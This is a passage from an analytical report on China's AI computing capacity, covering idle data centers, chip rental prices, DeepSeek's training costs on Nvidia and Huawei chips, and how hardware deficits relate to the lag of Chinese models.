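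Many sites are also far from their customers. A program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which began in 2022, put data centers in western regions where electricity is cheap. Its planners wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many sites had missed the target. Guo writes that the delay between some regions and Shanghai is as long as 100 milliseconds. He estimates that western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11% of the demand.

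A delay of 100 milliseconds would be a serious problem for controlling a car, but it hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish an answer, or to a training run inside one data center, as with chips rented in Malaysia. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is attracting several large technology companies because it has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing. A western location therefore does not prevent a data center from finding customers, though it probably hurts one that has little else to offer.

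Mixed hardware is harder to fix. Many centers use both Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. According to CAICT, a company that moves a model from one maker's chips to another's often has to rewrite a lot of code. Training on a mixed cluster is harder still, because the chips must constantly exchange results and the faster ones wait for the slower ones.

Guo reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are running at nearly full load, while most centers with lesser brands are idle. This is hard to reconcile with an average utilization near 30%. In ChinaTalk's count, Chinese designers other than Huawei account for only about 200,000 of the 1.8 million H100e inside China. Even if all of those were idle, about 89% of the capacity could still be in use. Either Nvidia and Huawei chips are less busy than Guo says, or the low averages give a small, empty center as much weight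 as a large, full one.

Guo's figures by size support the first explanation, at least in part.

| Size of center | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | over 70% of racks filled, servers 25–40% used |
| Around 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% |
| Around 1,000 chips, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 chips | no rate given, most losing money |

The largest clusters presumably contain mostly Nvidia or Huawei chips, yet Guo gives their servers some of the lowest rates in the table.

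### Shortages and rising rents in 2026

The companies that build and run China's leading models say they have hardly any spare chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost none of the AI chips in its cloud servers were idle. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving daily demand took up most of its computing power, leaving little for research, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned. Its president said this was because AI chips were hard to buy, China Securities Journal (2026) reports.

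Rental prices support executives' claims of a shortage, though executives also have reasons to blame a shortage for low spending or slow research. The table gives monthly rents for a server, normally with eight chips. The first rent comes from MIT Technology Review, and the others come from *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), both by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting firm.

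| Server | Date | Monthly rent (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2025 | 75,000 |
| H100, Yangtze River Delta | September 2026 | 82,500 |
| H100, northwest, one-year lease | October 2026 | 87,000 |
| A100, Yangtze River Delta | October 2026 | 39,000 |
| Ascend 910B, eastern China | September 2026 | 20,000 |

The H100's rent rose by about 10% in 18 months but remained less than half its peak of around 180,000 yuan. Chips usually lose value as newer ones appear, so even a small increase suggests that supply is tight. However, most of the figures are asking prices, and the leases differ in length.

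The price to buy a server rose much more. An eight-chip H200 server cost over $900,000 in China in late October 2026, about triple the price a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese companies had also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards that year to make up for the shortage. They would probably not have bought them if the idle chips in western China could do the same work.

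The 910B rents for less than an H100 partly because it is slower. But even per unit of peak computing speed, its rent is roughly 15 to 40% lower, depending on which published speed is right. This discount roughly measures how much a count in H100e overstates what customers think Huawei's chip is worth.

### What happened to the idle capacity

Customers absorbed some of the idle capacity. SMM reported in October 2026 that they were taking up the cheapest remaining A100s, and the lowest rent for an A100 server rose by 8.6% in a single update. Local governments also abandoned some projects. Reuters counted over 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. There are no reports of large-scale scrapping.

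To slow construction, the state planning agency tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and barred local governments from small projects. It wanted developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power and would reach a minimum level of use. Sixth Tone reports a goal of having at least 60% of data centers online by the end of the year, but centers that are switched on and mostly idle could meet it.

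By June 2026, China had over 500 AI data centers in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Its official AI computing capacity had reached 2,185,000 petaflops, up 177% from a year earlier, according to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. CAICT found that only seven provinces had filled more than 75% of their data center racks.

If 25% of the official total was in use in mid-2025 and 30% in mid-2026, the capacity in use would have more than tripled, from about 200,000 to 660,000 H100e. Idle capacity would also have grown, from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. These numbers are rough, because officials may have widened their count and the percentages may not apply to everything they counted. Still, they show how demand for computing power can grow substantially without reducing idle capacity.

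Nobody seems to have tracked the same data centers from 2025 to 2026, so the chips idle in 2026 may not be the ones that were idle a year earlier. Huxiu reports that one site in western China had filled less than 20% of a new building designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) finds that advanced chips are scarce while weaker ones go unused, and blames incompatible software and poor scheduling.

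### Idle chips as a reserve

A government could assign idle chips to one urgent project, so an analyst who counted only chips in use would miss this reserve. In the example above, the 75,000 H100e without customers could complete a training run of 50 million H100e-hours in about four weeks if they worked as one cluster. If China really has 1.5 million idle H100e, that is more than the 1.2 million at Colossus 2.

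Some of the reasons the chips are idle would not matter to a government. It could provide work for a badly planned center that has no customers. A cluster designed for training would suit a national training project, and its distance from Shanghai would make little difference.

The greater difficulty is that the idle chips are spread across hundreds of sites and come from different makers. Fast links between sites are getting cheaper. Fang Lei, whose company sells computing power, told China Securities Journal that an AI developer can now combine chips from providers in two places. But links between cities are still much slower than links inside a data center, and Guo warns that efficiency falls sharply when a network combines different makers' chips.

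Beijing is building a network to sell and direct spare capacity, and wants to connect public computing power nationwide by 2028. By the end of 2025, its trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 petaflops of capacity, according to a National Data Administration report cited in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7% of the official AI total, or roughly 111,000 H100e if all of it is AI capacity. The state could also order a company to hand over its chips, so the 7% is a better guide to what it could use at short notice than to the most it could take.

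The idle chips would be more useful for inference than for training. Thousands of copies of a finished model can run at separate sites without exchanging much data, so slow connections and small clusters matter less. Engineers would still have to adapt the model to each type of chip, which they could do in advance for Huawei's but might not bother doing for a dozen lesser brands.

A government with the power to commandeer chips would probably do better to take ones already in use, rather than idle ones, for a large training run. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent already have large clusters with working software and experienced staff. Taking those clusters would interrupt services that millions of people use, but the project could start much sooner than if engineers first had to connect idle chips from across the country.

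## DeepSeek: what software and efficient training add to a chip count

In December 2024 DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had trained in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Their combined computing power is about 0.1% of the total that ChinaTalk counted inside China in early 2026. In 2025, according to news reports, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but could not finish. An analyst could not have predicted either result from an accurate count of China's AI chips.

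### The final training run of DeepSeek-V3

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of each stage of training, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
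| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training, to make it a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and the smaller experiments that tested designs and data. The company priced the run as if it had rented the chips, so the figure also doesn't show what it spent on buying them.

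DeepSeek had far more chips than it used for V3's final run. TechNode (2025), citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, on 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, 30,000 of them H20s. That number probably describes the company's whole stock rather than one training run. The H20s are equivalent to about 4,500 H100e in total, and the other 20,000 chips count as one H100e each, so the stock would be about 24,500 H100e, or 12 times what V3's final run used. Renting just the 20,000 stronger chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million.

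The reported hours are believable. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) sets out the usual way to estimate a model's arithmetic, which is six operations per weight for each training token, plus an allowance for relating each token to the ones before it. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which contains many small networks and sends each token through a few of them. Leaving out the allowance, pre-training took:

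6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's training run averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second on each H800 over 2.664 million chip-hours. Its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was therefore about 35% against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak, neither of which is extraordinary.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 followed the known relationships between a model's size, its data and the computing needed to train it. The match was close partly because the paper applied a rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per weight, to all 671 billion weights. Applying the rule only to the 37 billion weights that are active at once gives 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what DeepSeek used.

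V3 took little chip time to train, mainly because of its design. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would need 18 times as much arithmetic, but it would probably also be a better model, so the real saving is less than 18-fold. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format and had the chips exchange data while calculating.

### CUDA, CANN and the R2 run

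Researchers usually describe a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Other software turns each operation into instructions for a particular chip. It also controls what stays in the chip's fastest memory, divides the work among thousands of chips and moves results between them. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN.

Nvidia's CUDA came out 12 years before Huawei's CANN, and developers often complain that CANN crashes, has bugs and is poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert code written for CUDA. Software can matter more than the chip. Epoch AI finds that on identical hardware, one program can run a finished model more than ten times as fast as another.

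Unreliable software does more damage in training than in inference. If a chip fails while serving users, the others keep working. In a large training run, the chips must exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop them all. Suppose each chip fails once in five years. A cluster of 10,000 then has a failure every 4.4 hours, which engineers can manage by saving the run's progress often. If bad software makes failures five times as common, the cluster has one about every 53 minutes and may spend much of its time restarting.

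DeepSeek seems to have had problems of this sort. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends after the company released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and then went back to Nvidia chips for training. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites analysts who blamed unstable chips and slow links between them, and an academic, Ritwik Gupta, who said people considered Huawei's software inferior.

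These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the Ascends may not be the only reason for the delay. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported the delay in August. In June, The Information had reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was unhappy with R2's performance and that the company was short of H20s. The failure does show a problem with adding Ascends to a national total, because an Ascend that can't stay running through a large training job is useless for that job, whatever its H100e.

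### The hardware behind V4

DeepSeek kept preparing for Chinese chips. A week after the reports about R2, it said the number format of its V3.1 model suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). On April 24, 2026, it released a preview of V4 and said it had optimized the model for Ascend chips.

That does not mean DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but "training" could mean pre-training, which takes most of the computing, or the cheaper stages afterward. Cunningham finds in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that the evidence does not establish that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for pre-training. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that a method for overlapping calculation and communication, tested on both Nvidia and Huawei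 chips, made typical inference jobs run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The version of the code that DeepSeek published is for CUDA.

More detail comes from a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which began circulating online in July 2026, according to The Low Down, a business newsletter. The transcript is probably genuine at least in part, since Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek had paused a follow-on funding round.

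In the leaked text, Liang says DeepSeek has been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham checked this ratio against published specifications and his own model of how the chips perform. The table applies Cunningham's ratios to the 16,000 chips, using the GB300, a recent Blackwell system, for comparison.

| What the chips are for | Ascends per Nvidia chip | 16,000 Ascends equal |
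|---|---|---|
| Holding and reading data in memory | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Running finished models | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Liang's ratio is therefore fair for inference but greatly overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training. If the chips are Ascend 950s, counting in H100e gives a ratio of about five to one, so it also overstates their value for training. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training, which is mostly generating answers with the model and scoring them.

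### MFU on thousands of Ascends

Huawei has published much better training results than the R2 story would suggest. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0% for training a 718-billion-weight model on about 6,000 Ascends, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before Huawei improved the software. Each chip then did 59% more useful work, even though larger clusters usually lose more time to communication. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar changes raised a smaller model's MFU by 35%.

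Some training runs on Nvidia chips do worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pre-training on B300s. The table compares three runs by peak 16-bit performance, treating Huawei's chips as 910Bs, the type Huawei's researchers used in their simulations.

| Model | Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | MFU | Useful work per chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
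| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 989 | 35% | 343 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 376 | 30% | 113 |
| Beam | B300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

The B300s had the lowest MFU but did the most work. A high MFU means engineers have used a chip well, and a slow chip can be easier to keep busy than a fast one.

Huawei's 30% is probably close to the best that anyone could get from Ascends at the time. Its researchers simulated around 10,000 possible model designs and picked one that suited the chip. A customer with its own design, as DeepSeek presumably had for R2, would probably get less. The 30% also depends on which of the 910B's published peak speeds Huawei used. A run with an MFU of 30% against the lowest peak would have an MFU of 21% against the highest.

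These figures also raise doubts about Cunningham's ratio for training. The newer 910C has twice the 910B's peak, so at 30% of peak it would do about 226 trillion useful operations per second. A B300 in the Beam run did only about twice that, far short of Cunningham's eight to ten times. For his ratio to hold, Nvidia's chips would have to do much better than they did for Beam, perhaps by using 8-bit arithmetic, or the Ascends would have to lose a lot of time to failures.

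Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed the largest training run on Chinese chips. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, an MoE model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 of them and never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably 910Bs. He estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, assuming an MFU of 30% and allowing for lost time.

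V3 took about 116,000 chip-days. On these figures, LongCat needed about 15 times as many chip-days for three times the arithmetic, so an H800 did about five times as much useful work per day as a 910B. The H800's peak speed is only 2.6 times as high. Outsiders can't verify Meituan's account, but if it is right, the R2 failure came from engineering problems that Chinese companies have since partly solved, though they still need considerably more chips for the same work.

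### From useful compute to delay

The useful arithmetic in a training run comes from four quantities:

Useful compute = chips × peak speed × MFU × time

A national total covers only the first two. The third matters to a chip count roughly as accuracy mattered to a missile count. The fourth includes only the hours when the chips are in use.

How good a model this arithmetic produces depends on algorithmic efficiency, which improves as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, it is worth as much as doubling all the chips:

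Effective compute = useful compute × algorithmic efficiency

DeepSeek's models suggest how fast efficiency can improve. V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, uses 13 billion weights per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter less than V3's. Before post-training, V4-Flash still beat V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests.

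Suppose one country has a seventh of another's hardware. China is probably not that far behind if rented chips count as Chinese. ChinaTalk's total with rentals is 2.8 million H100e, against about 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, so even if all the rest were American, the ratio would be about six. The delay that a hardware deficit causes is:

Delay in years = log(hardware deficit) ÷ log(yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)

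The yearly gain is uncertain, so the table uses two assumed rates. The last row is the ratio of Nvidia's expected 2026 output of computing power to Huawei's.

| Hardware deficit | Delay at 6x a year | Delay at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 7x | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 25x | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

If better methods make training 6x more efficient each year, a follower with one-seventh of the leader's hardware will be able to train today's leading model in about 13 months. But the leader can use the same methods on its hardware, so it will still be sevenfold ahead in effective compute by then. This assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time and that the hardware ratio stays constant.

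### Why Chinese models trail by less than the hardware suggests

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, its larger V4 model, trails the best American models by about three to six months, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

This is DeepSeek's own estimate, based on reasoning benchmarks in the spring of 2026. V4-Pro's distance from the leading models varied by task. It still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, which carry out tasks on their own, it only approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. A lag measured from public releases also leaves out models that American laboratories have trained but not yet released.

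Even a six-month lag is less than half the 13 to 21 months that a sevenfold deficit implies. At the same assumed rates of progress, a lag of three to six months would correspond to a deficit of only 1.3x to 2.4x.

Much of the difference is probably because no lab trains one model on a whole country's chips. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion weights per token, on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. 10,000 H800s could do this in 33 days at the speed DeepSeek got from them for V3. Those 10,000 chips make up about 0.6% of the computing power ChinaTalk counted inside China. CSIS made the same argument against comparing national totals.

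Efficient design helps too, but it would shorten the lag only if Chinese methods were better than American ones. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can copy them. The American companies with the best models publish much less, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek gets more from each chip than its rivals do.

A follower can use published research to keep up without running every failed experiment itself. DeepSeek's V4 uses Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that other researchers published in 2024, and a technique that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI. Huawei's Pangu Ultra uses a memory-saving design that DeepSeek had published. Such borrowing can bring a follower close to what is publicly known, but not to what the leaders keep secret.

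A follower can also train on another model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. This can take very little computing. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of an R1 model, and all of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. V4 learned from a set of DeepSeek's specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding. In both cases DeepSeek describes using its own models as teachers. A Chinese laboratory that trained on an American model's answers would get some of the benefit of American chips, which a count of Chinese hardware leaves out. A follower that depended heavily on this would tend to stay a few months behind, because it can't copy a model before its release. V4's lag fits that pattern, but it fits the other explanations equally well.

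Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Developers know the public tests and can prepare for them. A model can score higher by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek credits V4-Pro's reasoning results to this. A benchmark score usually doesn't show how much computing each answer took. Suppose a follower has a seventh of the leader's chips and needs three times as much computing per answer to get the same score. It can then give only a twenty-first as many answers.

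One model needs only a small share of the chips, and published methods spread. Together, these two facts could explain most of the short lag. The evidence is too weak to say how much distillation and flattering benchmarks add.

### What a hardware total still limits

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough computing power to build leading models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as saying "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" and suggesting that China could use four or ten times as many chips. This can work for one training run, as Meituan's claim suggests, but not for a whole country if its chipmakers produce fewer and weaker chips, as Huawei does compared with Nvidia.

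Liang seems to disagree with Huang. In the leaked transcript, he names computing power as the one thing keeping China's top laboratories from catching up with American ones, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). He was speaking to investors whose money could buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he also knew how much computing DeepSeek's research needed, and executives at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints.

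Most of a laboratory's computing goes into finding out what to train. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the total for a model. On that basis, developing V4-Pro would have taken the equivalent of 10,000 H800s more than five months, compared with 33 days for the final run alone. He also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five. The comparison relies on his doubtful ratio for training, but even if the Ascends took only 20 days, a laboratory with GB300s could learn from four runs in the time its rival needed for one.

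Fewer experiments could also slow algorithmic progress, which the delay calculation assumes is the same for both sides. If the leader improved its methods sixfold in a year and kept them secret, while the follower improved its own only threefold, a sevenfold deficit in effective compute would become fourteenfold.

The number of users a country can serve depends even more directly on its total number of chips. In June 2025, TechNode reported that the shortage of H20s was affecting DeepSeek's ability to run R1 as well as to develop R2. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, and that demand for its paid services is 3 to 10 trillion. If everyone used V4-Pro, the chips might just meet demand or fall well short. If most people used V4-Flash, they could handle 11 to 17 trillion.

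DeepSeek has stretched its chip supply by designing models that need less computation and memory. With a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as V3.2 did, and a tenth as much memory to keep track of the text. The savings should be smaller in short conversations, where keeping track of earlier text accounts for less of the computation. DeepSeek still reportedly plans to install 160,000 more Ascend chips, ten times the number in the leaked transcript.
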